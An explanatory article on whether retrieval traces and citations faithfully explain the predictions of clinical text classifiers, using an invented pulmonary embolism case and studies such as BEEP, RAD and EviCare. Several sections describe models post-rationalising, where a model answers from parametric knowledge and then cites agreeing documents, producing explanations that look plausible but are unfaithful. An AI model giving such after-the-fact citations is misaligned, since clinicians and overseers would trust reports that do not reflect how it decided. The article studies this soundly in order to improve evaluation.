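# Do retrieval traces faithfully explain the diagnoses of clinical text classifiers?

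## What is a retrieval trace, and what would make it a faithful explanation?

A clinical text classifier is a computer model that reads clinical text, such as an admission note or a discharge letter, and outputs a diagnosis, a diagnosis code (the standard label that hospitals use for billing and statistics) or a risk. Some are trained encoders, which are neural networks that turn a text into numbers and then turn those numbers into a probability for each possible diagnosis. Others are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which receive the clinical text together with written instructions (the prompt). Either kind can work from its parametric knowledge alone, meaning what it learned in training.

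Parametric knowledge goes out of date, and its sources are hard to look up. Many developers therefore have the system search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the patient, which the model reads alongside the note before making its prediction. This design is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, a review by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), gives the usual reasons for using it: more accurate and credible diagnoses, fewer fabricated statements, and medical knowledge that developers can update without retraining the model.

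Another advantage of this design is that the system can show the clinician the passages as evidence for its prediction. Sometimes the passages do explain why the model made that prediction, as a reader would naturally assume. But the model may instead have reached the diagnosis from the note and its parametric knowledge, in which case the passages agree with the prediction but did not contribute to it.

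### One admission note, from query to citation

In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman comes to an emergency department, and her admission note reads: "Sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain since this morning. Right hip replacement three weeks ago. Heart rate 112, oxygen saturation 90% on room air. Right calf swollen. No fever."

The system begins by forming a query, which may be the whole note or a shorter text that a language model writes from it. An embedding model then converts the query into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive similar vectors. The system has already done the same for every passage in its collection, so it can compare the query's vector with all the others and rank the passages by similarity. Most of the text-based systems that Zhou and colleagues reviewed retrieve in this way. Each retrieved piece of text is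 a snippet, and in the invented case the top of the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Snippet | Source | Similarity | Reached the model? | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Recent surgery, a fast heart rate and signs of a clot in the leg make pulmonary embolism more likely." | Guideline | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | "Blood thinner stopped on day 8 because the wound was bleeding." | The patient's discharge letter after the hip operation | 0.79 | Yes | No |
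| 3 | "Pneumonia in patients over 65 often presents without fever." | Research abstract | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| 4 | "Breathlessness is a common first symptom of heart failure." | Textbook | 0.66 | No | No |

The system puts the note and the first three snippets in the model's input and drops the fourth snippet. The model outputs "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs) with a probability of 0.88 and cites snippet 1.

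The retrieval trace records the query, the ranked snippets and their scores, the snippets that reached the model, and the citation. A thorough trace also includes the version of the document collection, how the system cut documents into snippets, and the search settings. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* that systems that look alike can behave differently when these details differ.

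All of this describes what went into the model and what came out of it. The similarity score of 0.84 beside snippet 1 measures how closely the guideline passage resembles the query, and the system computed it before the classifier had predicted anything. An ordinary trace does not record how much the passage influenced the diagnosis, but some research systems add this information. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system for general-knowledge questions that saves the retrieved documents and an audit of the citations. It can then delete one document at a time, generate the answer again and save the difference.

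The snippets in the table also differ in kind. Snippets 1, 3 and 4 are external knowledge, which is text from outside the patient's record, such as guidelines, textbooks, research papers or knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between concepts). Snippet 2 is record evidence, which is an excerpt from the patient's own notes or a summary of them. The guideline passage in snippet 1 contains a general rule and no facts about this woman. A large language model very probably learned this rule in training, so it could apply the rule without reading the snippet. The discharge letter in snippet 2 contains a fact about her, though it doesn't mention pulmonary embolism. The letter cannot have been in the model's training data, so if the prediction reflects the stopped blood thinner and the admission note doesn't mention it, that information came from snippet 2.

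Most research on retrieval in health care concerns external knowledge. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 157 health-care studies of language models with retrieval. Of these, 119 drew on public sources, alone or with other sources, and only 21 explicitly searched health records.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the distinction central to this question, between plausible and faithful explanations, which earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For instance, a developer can train a separate program on human-written explanations to produce a fluent justification for each prediction. The justifications will sound right because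 the program learned from human examples, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. A clinician reading snippet 1 is in a similar position. The passage is medically sound and fits the patient, so it makes the prediction more credible. If the model actually responded to something else, such as the mere presence of an orthopaedic letter in its input, that credibility is misplaced and the clinician has no way to notice.

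Several common ways of checking explanations do not measure faithfulness. Asking clinicians whether the snippets justify the diagnosis measures plausibility, because clinicians cannot see how the model reached it. Comparing the snippets with evidence chosen by experts has the same weakness. It also fails when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show the bad evidence. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

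They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so there will always be some input on which the two differ. A more useful question is how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. A retrieval trace could well be faithful for rare diseases, about which a model learned little in training, but much less so for common ones.

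### When is a citation faithful?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, carry the idea over to citations. Let *s* be a statement that the model generates and *A* the set of documents that the system retrieved for it. A citation that links *s* to a document *a* is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* belongs to *A*, so the system really did retrieve it;
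- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* causally affected *s*.

Citation correctness covers only the second condition. A person can check it by reading the document, and so can a program that judges whether one text implies another. The third condition is harder to check. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that contains this fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from knowledge stored in its parameters and then searched the documents for one that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation, and their experiment on general-knowledge questions found signs of it. The answer and the citation are the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the output which one occurred.

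Some systems fail the third condition by design. If a system writes its answer first and then searches for supporting documents, those documents cannot have influenced the answer. The same is true if a system reads retrieved documents, writes an answer, and then runs a fresh search to find its citations. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Cited but Unused* that choosing citations after writing the answer produces agreement by construction, so support is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful citation. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, between corroborative attribution, which finds a source that agrees with an output, and contributive attribution, which finds a source that caused it. They were describing training data in the second case, but the distinction fits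 retrieved snippets equally well.

Testing a causal condition requires an intervention. Wallat and colleagues derive two expectations for a faithful citation. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the statement or make the model reach it another way. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Researchers therefore run counterfactual edits, which change the content of a piece of evidence, and removal tests, which delete the evidence and measure how the prediction changes.

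The definition needs some adjustment to fit a classifier. The "statement" is now a diagnosis, a code or a risk, and a guideline passage can support it only in combination with facts about the patient. A snippet's effect also comes in degrees, so it can contribute to a prediction without deciding it. For example, deleting snippet 1 might lower the probability of pulmonary embolism from 0.88 to 0.60 but leave the predicted diagnosis unchanged.

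### What medical papers mean by "faithfulness"

Medical papers use the word "faithfulness" in a different sense from this literature. *A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology* uses a typical formula, F = |V| / |S|, where S is the set of statements in an answer and V is the subset that a checker can infer from the retrieved text. An answer with ten statements, nine of which follow from the snippets, scores 0.9. The review *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* likewise defines faithfulness as the degree to which the context grounds the output. This measure is useful because it exposes fabricated claims, but it only measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer, not whether the model used that text. A model that ignored every snippet and answered from parametric knowledge would also score 0.9 if nine of its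 ten statements happened to agree with the snippets.

One recent study shows how far the label can drift from any use of retrieved text. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, compared four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 test questions, most of them of the kind that patients ask after surgery. (The task was patient education, not diagnosis.) A second language model rated the "faithfulness" of each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. The mean scores were:

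| Version | Retrieval? | Mean "faithfulness" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuned (trained further on 450 example answers) | No | 4.4 |
| Retrieval only | Yes | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | Yes | 4.6 |

The baseline scored 3.7 even though it retrieved no text to be faithful to, so the score cannot measure the use of retrieved text. The fine-tuned version also worked without retrieval, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the retrieval version. This is to be expected, because the reference answers, the training examples and the searchable collection all came from the same source materials, and a model that has learned those materials can agree with them as well as a model that retrieves them. The baseline's lower score also does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because thirty of the questions had nothing to do with surgery and the baseline, which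 had no instructions to decline such questions, answered them all.

Other researchers use the term *faithfulness* more strictly. The study *Transforming dementia caregiver support with AI-powered social robotics* compared a retrieval system with a plain language model and computed faithfulness only for the retrieval system. In their review, Zhao and colleagues similarly count a test as one of faithfulness if it checks the output against the retrieved evidence, and exclude tests that compare the output only with an outside reference.

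By that standard, 41 of their 157 studies (26.1%) evaluated faithfulness. Twelve (7.6%) checked whether the cited sources were real and supported the text that cited them, and 116 (73.9%) did not verify support from evidence in any form. Automated metrics (117 studies) and human ratings (94) were far more common than either check. None of the review's categories covers tests of whether the retrieved evidence changed the output, so the 41 studies count as evaluating faithfulness only because they assessed whether evidence supported the output. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that a citation that looks correct may still be a rationalisation after the fact.

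### Supported or not, used or not

So support and use are separate properties of a cited snippet, and four combinations are possible. The case of the woman with the swollen calf can illustrate each one.

Suppose first that the model cites the guideline passage and deleting the passage lowers the model's probability of pulmonary embolism from 0.88 to 0.60. The passage supports the diagnosis and the model used it, so the citation fully meets the definition of faithful.

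Now suppose that the probability stays at 0.88 when the passage is gone. The passage supports the diagnosis just as well as before, but the model did not need it: breathlessness, recent surgery and a swollen calf were enough, given what it learned in training. The clinician sees exactly the same screen in both cases. (A second snippet with the same content could also keep the probability up, which is one reason why removal tests need careful reading.)

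A snippet can also drive a prediction that it does not support. Suppose the search retrieves a line from an admission two years earlier, "CT scan: pulmonary embolism excluded", and the model cites it. The old scan is not evidence of a clot today, but the words "pulmonary embolism" might still raise the predicted probability of one if the model is sensitive to the disease name and not to the negation. The citation fails Wallat and colleagues' definition, which requires support. It is still a faithful explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's broader sense, because it correctly reports what influenced the model, and a clinician who read it would discover the mistake. The broader sense is often more useful for diagnosis because it includes explanations that reveal errors.

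Finally, the model might cite the abstract on pneumonia for its diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, even though deleting the abstract doesn't change the diagnosis. The abstract neither supports the diagnosis nor influenced it. This kind of unused citation is less misleading than the other, because anyone who reads the abstract will see that it is about a different disease.

These combinations cover only the snippets that the model cites. The discharge letter with the stopped blood thinner might have raised the probability more than the guideline did without being cited. Faizan and Alharthi label such documents "uncited influential". In their worked example, a question about whether two film directors shared a nationality, one of the cited sources had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output when removed. The figure of seven needs some caution because their threshold for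 "influential" is set so that about half of the documents will usually pass it. Even so, a clinician who checks every cited snippet can miss uncited evidence that mattered.

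## How does retrieved text enter a diagnostic prediction?

A retrieved snippet can influence a diagnosis only if the model receives it before making the diagnosis. Some systems make the diagnosis first and then search for text about it. In others, the classifier turns the snippets into numbers and combines them with the note, or a language model reads them as part of its prompt. In still others, one model makes the diagnosis and a language model then uses retrieved text to explain it.

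### Searching after the prediction

Suppose a classifier reads only the admission note of the woman with the swollen calf and outputs "pulmonary embolism" with a probability of 0.88. The system then combines this label with details from the note into a query, such as "pulmonary embolism after hip replacement", and the search returns the guideline passage about surgery and blood clots. Deleting that passage from the collection would change the evidence the clinician sees but not the probability.

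If the classifier had predicted pneumonia for the same woman, the query would have contained the word "pneumonia", and the search might well have returned the abstract on pneumonia without fever. A large medical library contains a suitable passage for almost any diagnosis. Such passages can still help a clinician judge whether the diagnosis is reasonable, but a removal test on them would be pointless, because the search runs after the prediction and removing a passage cannot change it.

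The order is less clear in systems that go through several rounds. If a language model reads the passages and changes the diagnosis to heart failure, the passages come after the original diagnosis but before the revised one. A useful trace therefore records when each search took place and which version of the diagnosis followed it.

### Merging abstracts with the note

Naik, Parasa and colleagues (2021), in *Literature-Augmented Clinical Outcome Prediction*, built a system called BEEP that combines research abstracts with a patient's admission note. BEEP predicts outcomes in intensive care, not diagnoses: whether the patient will need a ventilator for more than seven days, whether the patient will die in hospital, and how long the stay will last (in four bands, from under three days to over two weeks). Its steps are typical of systems that merge retrieved text with a note:

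1. For each outcome, the developers collect the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, that deal with that outcome. The three collections hold between 81,000 and 94,000 abstracts each.
2. Two search methods run over the collection. One picks out the problems, tests and treatments in the note, drops those that the note negates (such as "no fever"), and matches the rest to standard medical subject headings. The other compares the vector of the note with the vectors of the abstracts.
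3. A slower model, the reranker, reads the note together with one abstract at a time and gives each abstract a relevance score.
4. The top *k* abstracts go to the classifier along with the note. The developers tried 1, 5 and 10 as values of *k*.

All of this happens before BEEP makes a prediction, so the abstracts can influence it. But the relevance score, like the similarity score in the earlier example, does not measure that influence. The reranker learned to assign relevance scores from 30 patient notes, each paired with about 1,000 abstracts labeled as relevant or not.

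Naik and colleagues tried four ways of combining the abstracts. Let *Q* be the note and *D*₁ to *D*ₖ the abstracts. The encoder *E* turns a text into a vector, *w*ᵢ is the relevance score of abstract *D*ᵢ, and *c* is a possible outcome, such as death in hospital.

| Method | Formula | What BEEP combines |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | L = (1/k) Σ E(Dᵢ) | The vectors of the abstracts |
| Weighted averaging | L = Σ wᵢ E(Dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ | The same vectors, weighted by relevance |
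| Soft voting | p(c) = (1/k) Σ p(c given Q and Dᵢ) | *k* separate predictions |
| Weighted voting | p(c) = Σ wᵢ p(c given Q and Dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ | The same predictions, weighted by relevance |

With the two averaging methods, BEEP joins the combined vector *L* to the note's vector, and a final linear layer turns the pair into a prediction. With the two voting methods, it pairs the note with each abstract, makes a separate prediction from each pair, and averages the probabilities.

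In an invented example, soft voting averages the probabilities of death predicted with each of three retrieved abstracts. These are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.32 for one patient and 0.60, 0.15 and 0.15 for another, so both patients get a final probability of 0.30. Removing any one abstract leaves the first patient's probability between 0.29 and 0.31, but removing the first abstract halves the second patient's to 0.15. An ordinary trace, which lists only the abstracts, their relevance scores and the final probability, could look identical for both patients.

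Even the separate votes would not show how much each abstract contributed, because every vote also depends on the note. Three votes of about 0.30 could mean that the note alone would have given 0.30, or that it would have given 0.10 and each abstract raised it by about 0.20. The averaging methods allow a somewhat better account, because a linear layer adds up its inputs and a developer can calculate each abstract's share of the total. Naik and colleagues do not report these shares.

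### Why BEEP's average gain does not explain one prediction

Naik and colleagues tested BEEP on admission notes from a Boston hospital, using two encoders already trained on medical text, BLUEBERT and UMLSBERT. The table gives the AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. For death in hospital, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

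| Outcome | Encoder | Note only | Note and abstracts (range over the four methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation | BLUEBERT | 54.27 | 57.21–58.16 |
| Long ventilation | UMLSBERT | 56.44 | 55.92–59.43 |
| Death in hospital | BLUEBERT | 81.49 | 83.90–84.26 |
| Death in hospital | UMLSBERT | 83.34 | 83.30–84.65 |
| Length of stay | BLUEBERT | 73.22 | 71.49–72.58 |
| Length of stay | UMLSBERT | 72.19 | 71.02–72.71 |

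With BLUEBERT, the abstracts improved predictions of death by up to 2.77 points but worsened predictions of length of stay under all four methods. Among the tenth of death predictions in which the model was most confident, the share that were correct rose from 46% to between 68% and 73%, although the model also found fewer of the patients who died (16–18% instead of 24%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Much larger studies have since tested whether retrieval helps medical predictions in general.

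Even if the gain in predicting death in hospital is entirely real, a clinician can't tell from it whether a particular abstract affected a particular patient's prediction. The gain is an average over 9,830 test patients, and the abstracts can raise the predicted risk for some, lower it for others and leave it unchanged for many. It also comes from comparing a whole set of abstracts with none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one abstract. In addition, the researchers trained the note-only model separately, so it has its own weights, and a patient's prediction can differ between the two models for reasons other than the text of the abstracts.

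A retrieved abstract can influence the prediction by repeating the topic of the patient's note, while the finding that the clinician reads in it, such as a death rate from a trial, plays no part. When Naik and colleagues had the classifier predict death from the retrieved abstracts alone, without the note, its AUROC was still about 69 to 71. The abstracts are not about the patient, but the system used the note to choose them, so their topics reveal a good deal about the patient's condition. For example, a patient whose abstracts all concern cirrhosis probably has cirrhosis.

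For each prediction task, a specialist in biomedical language processing examined ten cases in which the retrieved abstracts had greatly increased the model's confidence, five in the correct outcome and five in an incorrect one. The specialist sorted the top five abstracts in each case by their relevance and the evidence they offered. For ventilation and death, helpful abstracts were more common when the model had become more confident in the correct outcome, and unhelpful ones were more common when it had become more confident in the wrong one. For length of stay, most abstracts were unhelpful in both groups.

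This pattern suggests that the quality of the set of abstracts matters, but it doesn't show how much each abstract influenced the prediction. In one example, the specialist reading the abstract supplied much of the reasoning. The patient had a torn aorta, and the abstract listed factors that predict death after surgery for this condition. The specialist did not find these factors in the patient's note and took their absence as a weak sign that the patient would survive. This is a sensible inference for a person to make, but the analysis doesn't show that the encoder made it.

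Naik and colleagues came close to measuring the influence of single abstracts, though their aim was to train the search on BEEP's predictions. They took the top 100 abstracts for a note and labelled an abstract 1 if adding it to the note made BEEP more confident in the correct outcome, and 0 otherwise. The search trained on these labels did no better than the old one. Such a label would be more informative as an explanation than the relevance score, because it compares the prediction for one patient with and without one abstract. But it discards the size of the change, and it requires the correct outcome, which a clinician at the bedside does not know.

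### Guidelines that are the same for every patient

*RAD* (2025) describes a classifier that combines guideline text with a patient's images, written reports and laboratory results. Unlike BEEP, it predicts diagnoses. Its largest dataset has 51,830 cases with chest X-rays and covers 53 diagnoses.

RAD searches once per disease rather than once per patient, using the disease's name, such as "bronchitis", as the query. It retrieves ten documents from Wikipedia, PubMed, clinical guidelines and textbooks, and a language model condenses them into one text of about 500 words. The developers prepare these texts before they train the classifier. Preparing them for all 53 diseases took about half an hour.

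The texts affect the classifier during both training and prediction. During training, an additional objective pulls the vectors of a patient's image and report towards the vectors of the guidelines for the patient's diseases. When the trained classifier makes a prediction, a decoder compares each guideline with the patient's data and gives more weight to the parts of the data that match it. A parallel decoder does the same with the disease names alone.

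The guidelines come before the diagnosis, so in principle they can shape it. But the classifier receives the same 53 texts for every patient, so the bronchitis guideline alone cannot explain why the classifier diagnosed bronchitis in one patient and not in the next. A faithful explanation would also have to identify which of the patient's findings mattered under that guideline.

*RAD* includes an ablation, a test that removes components and measures performance again. The measure is F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of predicted diagnoses that are correct with the share of true diagnoses that the model finds. F1 was 34.91 with neither the training objective nor the decoders, 39.34 with the objective alone, 39.22 with the decoders alone, and 39.71 with both.

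The difference of almost five points can't be attributed to the guideline text alone, because the researchers replaced the decoders with a simpler neural network, which removed both the text and a more capable architecture. A cleaner test would keep the decoders and give them the wrong text, for instance by swapping the bronchitis and heart failure guidelines. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the content of the guidelines could hardly be driving them.

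The closest experiment in *RAD* varies the source of the retrieved text. F1 was 39.77 with Wikipedia as the only source, 38.54 with only research papers, and 40.18 when the researchers randomly dropped one of the four sources for each guideline. *RAD* treats this stability as a strength, but the experiment cannot rule out that F1 was stable because the classifier made little use of the details in the text, or because all the sources contained the same few essential facts.

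### Does "guideline recall" measure influence?

*RAD* also proposes a score for explanations, called guideline recall, and presents it as evidence that the guidelines drive the diagnoses. A program lists the indicators that a guideline mentions, such as "white blood cell count", and looks for matching words in the patient's text. For each indicator it finds, it averages the attention weights on the matching words. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that determine how strongly the network draws on each part of the input at a given step. An indicator counts as attended if its average exceeds a threshold. Guideline recall is the fraction of the indicators found that count as attended.

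If the guideline for pulmonary embolism mentioned heart rate, oxygen saturation and a blood test called D-dimer, the woman's admission note would match the first two. If the model gave enough attention to "oxygen saturation" but too little to "heart rate", the score would be 1/2. The missing blood test would not lower the score.

On the chest X-ray dataset, the score rose from 24.76% without RAD to 65.62% with it, and for the liver enzyme ALT, from 6.81% to 57.96%. These large increases show that RAD makes the network attend to terms that the guidelines mention. The score measures more than overlap between two texts, since a matching word counts only if it receives enough attention.

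But guideline recall does not measure influence on the diagnosis. The researchers never alter the ALT result, or the guideline's sentence about ALT, to check whether the diagnosis changes. Later layers may use, cancel out or ignore what attention passes on. A high score is also partly due to the design, because the decoder uses the guideline itself to search the patient's data. To test influence, the researchers would have to remove the attended indicators and compare the effect with that of removing other words of similar length.

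### Snippets in a language model's prompt

With a prompted language model, developers put the instructions, the patient's information and the snippets into a single text, so they don't need to merge any vectors. The model then writes its answer piece by piece. Each piece can depend on everything before it, so every snippet is available when the model writes the diagnosis.

Other parts of the retrieval trace have a more limited role. The snippet on heart failure in the earlier example never reached the model, so its text cannot have affected the answer. The similarity scores are usually left out of the prompt and matter only because they determine which snippets are included and in what order. The model writes the citation as part of the answer. If the citation comes after the diagnosis, it cannot have contributed to the diagnosis, though the cited snippet may have. If the developers ask for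 the evidence first, the model can draw on the citation when it writes the diagnosis.

*EviCare* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) predicts the diagnosis codes for a patient's next hospital visit from the codes of earlier visits, not from clinical notes. It assembles the evidence in its prompt in several stages, using lists and statistics instead of the passages other systems would use. A neural network trained on hospital records first selects the most likely diagnoses as candidates. The same network scores the patient's earlier diagnoses, and the system sorts them by score. For each candidate that would be new for the patient, the system finds the earlier diagnosis that has occurred with that candidate in the most other patients, and adds a line such as "Hypertension ⇒ Pulmonary heart disease". Finally, a language model (Qwen3-8B in the main experiments) receives all of this and ranks the candidates.

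The system looks up these links after the neural network has selected candidate diagnoses but before the language model produces the final ranking. A link can therefore help explain why the language model moved pulmonary heart disease up the list, but not why the neural network put it there. Zhang and colleagues suggest reading the links as an expression of the network's reasoning. The network may well have learned similar patterns, but the links come from a separate count of patients. A raw count also favours earlier diagnoses that are simply common.

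EviCare's ablation adds one type of evidence at a time. The table shows precision at 10 for diagnoses new to the patient and for all diagnoses. Precision at 10 is roughly the percentage of the system's ten highest-ranked diagnoses that are correct.

| Evidence in the prompt | New diagnoses | All diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Visit history only | 2.76 | 47.03 |
| With candidates | 12.11 | 50.81 |
| With candidates and sorted history | 14.34 | 52.61 |
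| With candidates, sorted history and links | 24.41 | 51.73 |

This is better evidence of use than the ablations of BEEP and RAD. The researchers did not retrain the language model between conditions, so the changes in the results must come from the prompt. Adding the links raised precision on new diagnoses by ten points, which means they changed many rankings. The ablation does not show whether the model responded to the medical content of the links, because each link also names a candidate a second time. A condition with false links would separate the two effects, but the experiment has none. Like BEEP's gain, the figures are averages over patients.

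An example from the paper shows why a single case needs its own test. EviCare correctly predicted heart failure in a patient and explained it with a chain of evidence from the adjustment of an implanted defibrillator, through disorders of the heart's electrical conduction, to heart failure. Zhang and colleagues call this explanation faithful because clinical trials support the progression, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that support only makes it plausible. The same language model also predicted heart failure when given the candidate diagnoses without the links, and its explanation then cited the patient's heart muscle disease and abnormal heart rhythm. The model evidently did not need the chain to predict heart failure, though the chain may have affected how highly EviCare ranked the diagnosis.

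### When the model sees only the snippets

EviCare's language model receives the patient's history as well as the added evidence, so it can always rely on the history instead. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes RED, a system for detecting depression from interviews. RED's final prediction, by contrast, uses only retrieved excerpts from the interview and some added background knowledge. The excerpts are record evidence because they come from the person's own words.

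RED begins with a language model that reads the whole interview and writes a profile of the person. From this profile it adapts a set of search queries, one for each of the eight symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire, such as poor sleep or loss of interest. For each symptom, the system retrieves the best-matching excerpt, asks a language model whether the evidence is enough, and continues with the next excerpt if it is not. It then adds related entries from a database about how people think and behave in social situations. In the last step, a language model reads this collection, *E*ₛ, and outputs "depressed" or "not depressed":

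ŷ = LLM(*E*ₛ, given the task instructions)

This formula does not include the full interview, so all of the model's information about the person at this point must come from the collected evidence. The evidence as a whole must therefore contribute to the prediction, which is an advantage over a prompt that contains the entire record. RED also predicted well on the development part of a benchmark of 189 interviews. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups, was 90.00, compared with 78.90 for the same language model with a direct prompt.

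The design does not show which excerpts affected the prediction. The model might base its answer on one remark about hopelessness and ignore twenty excerpts about sleep and appetite, but the clinician would still see all twenty-one. The added entries about social situations may also affect the answer, although they are not part of the interview. Zhang and colleagues point out that excerpts taken directly from the interview contain no invented content, but an accurate quotation can still have no effect on the prediction.

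The profile depends on the whole interview and shapes the queries, which determine the excerpts available to the last step. If the profile described someone as an overworked student, the queries might retrieve remarks about exams and miss one about a bereavement. The clinician would then see exactly what the final model received, but not the profile that led to the selection or the remarks that the search missed. A complete trace of RED would have to include the profile, the eight queries and the decisions to stop searching.

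### A classifier with a language model on top

In the remaining design, two models each produce a diagnosis. Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, combined a neural network that classifies blood counts with a language model that explains the result. Their classifier reads simulated numbers, not clinical text. The researchers had only five patient profiles for each of 103 diseases, and they used the correlations between blood values in these profiles to generate 30 artificial time courses per disease. The better of their two classifiers identified the disease behind an artificial time course with 94% accuracy.

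The retrieval happens outside the classifier. A program describes in words whether each blood value rises or falls, then uses the description to search 19 short entries on typical blood count patterns, drawn from British clinical guidance. The three best matches and the classifier's three most likely diseases then go into a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The model writes the most likely diagnosis, some alternatives, the supporting evidence and caveats. Under its instructions, it may cite only the retrieved entries.

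The classifier never received the entries, so they cannot have influenced its diagnosis, but they may have influenced the language model's. If a hospital displayed the classifier's diagnosis with the language model's text beneath it, the entries cited there would be an after-the-fact explanation, just as if the search had started from the label.

Feto and colleagues tested the explanations on 100 cases, of which 96 produced output in a usable format. The language model cited retrieved entries in 94 of the 96 (97.9%). Its main diagnosis matched the classifier's in only 72 (75%). In the other 24, the cited text accompanied a different diagnosis from the one it was supposed to explain.

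The disagreement often made the final answer worse. The classifier was right in 88 of the 96 cases, but the language model mentioned the true diagnosis anywhere in its answer in only 69. In at least 19 cases, then, the classifier had the right diagnosis and the prompt contained it, but the language model's answer left it out. Feto and colleagues attribute this to the retrieved entries, which can support another disease and lead the language model to override the classifier. This is plausible because the 19 available entries cannot cover all 103 diseases, and the search always returns three entries, however poor the match. But they did not run the same prompts without the entries, so the language model's own medical knowledge could also explain some of the changes.

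A larger language model, GPT-4o, then scored each answer from 1 to 5. Scores for diagnostic suitability averaged 4.15 when the classifier was right and 3.13 when it was wrong. Scores for grounding, or how well the retrieved evidence supports the answer, averaged 3.60 and 3.63, so an answer could appear equally well supported whether or not the classifier had made a mistake. However, the classifier was wrong in only eight cases, and the confidence interval for the difference in grounding runs from −0.46 to 0.42. The data are compatible with a moderate difference in either direction, and no clinician checked the scores.

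Even a perfect grounding score would give no information about the classifier. The classifier was trained on detailed simulated curves, while the language model was given the classifier's top predictions, along with entries that matched a rough description of which values went up or down. To find out why the classifier predicted a disease, one would have to change the curves and observe its output.

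### What the system has to save

All these designs require a record of what happened, and developers do not always keep one. *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes treatment plans for people with diabetes. The system retrieves 20 fragments from textbooks, guidelines and earlier cases, keeps the best five, and passes them to a language model instructed to cite evidence for its main recommendations. Thirty senior clinicians rated its plan for a single patient and gave it 4.47 out of 5 for adherence to evidence, the highest score of the six plans compared, two of which came from physicians.

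When the researchers later tried to examine the retrieval, they could not reliably reconstruct which ranked fragments the system had used. They had also not kept the exact internal prompts or the settings that control how the language model chooses its words. As a result, nobody can now check whether the five fragments supported the plan or test how removing one would change it. The clinicians' score reflects an overall impression rather than a check of individual citations, so it can't be used to settle either question.

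Without retrieval, specialist roles or a final synthesis, CDTD-Agent's language model scored 3.37 for adherence to evidence, a difference of 1.10 points from the full system. Because Zhang and colleagues removed all three components at once, this comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from retrieval. They acknowledge this and recommend that future studies save the retrieval logs for every query from the start.

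For a removal test, such a log must let a researcher repeat the original prediction exactly. It must include the text of each snippet as the model received it, the order of the snippets, the rest of the input and the versions of all the models. For a language model, it must also include the sampling settings. With random sampling, the same prompt can produce two different diagnoses, so a researcher who removed a snippet between two runs might attribute a chance difference to the removal.

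## How do removal tests work, and what can they show?

A removal test takes the classifier's probability for a diagnosis with the retrieved evidence and subtracts its probability without that evidence. The result depends heavily on which snippets the researcher removes together, what replaces them and how the researcher measures the change.

### The basic measurements

Let *x* be the full input (the patient's note and all the snippets), *y* the diagnosis that the model predicts from it, and *r* the snippets that the system cites. Four measurements are common:

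| Measurement | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | p(y given x) − p(y given x without snippet i) | The fall in probability when one snippet is missing |
| Comprehensiveness | p(y given x) − p(y given x without r) | The fall when all the cited snippets are missing |
| Sufficiency | p(y given x) − p(y given r only) | The fall when only the cited snippets are left |
| Label-flip rate | patients whose predicted diagnosis changes / patients tested | How often the removal changes the diagnosis itself |

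If the prediction depended on the cited snippets, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be low. A low sufficiency score means that the cited snippets were enough, because the predicted probability fell only slightly when the classifier was given them alone.

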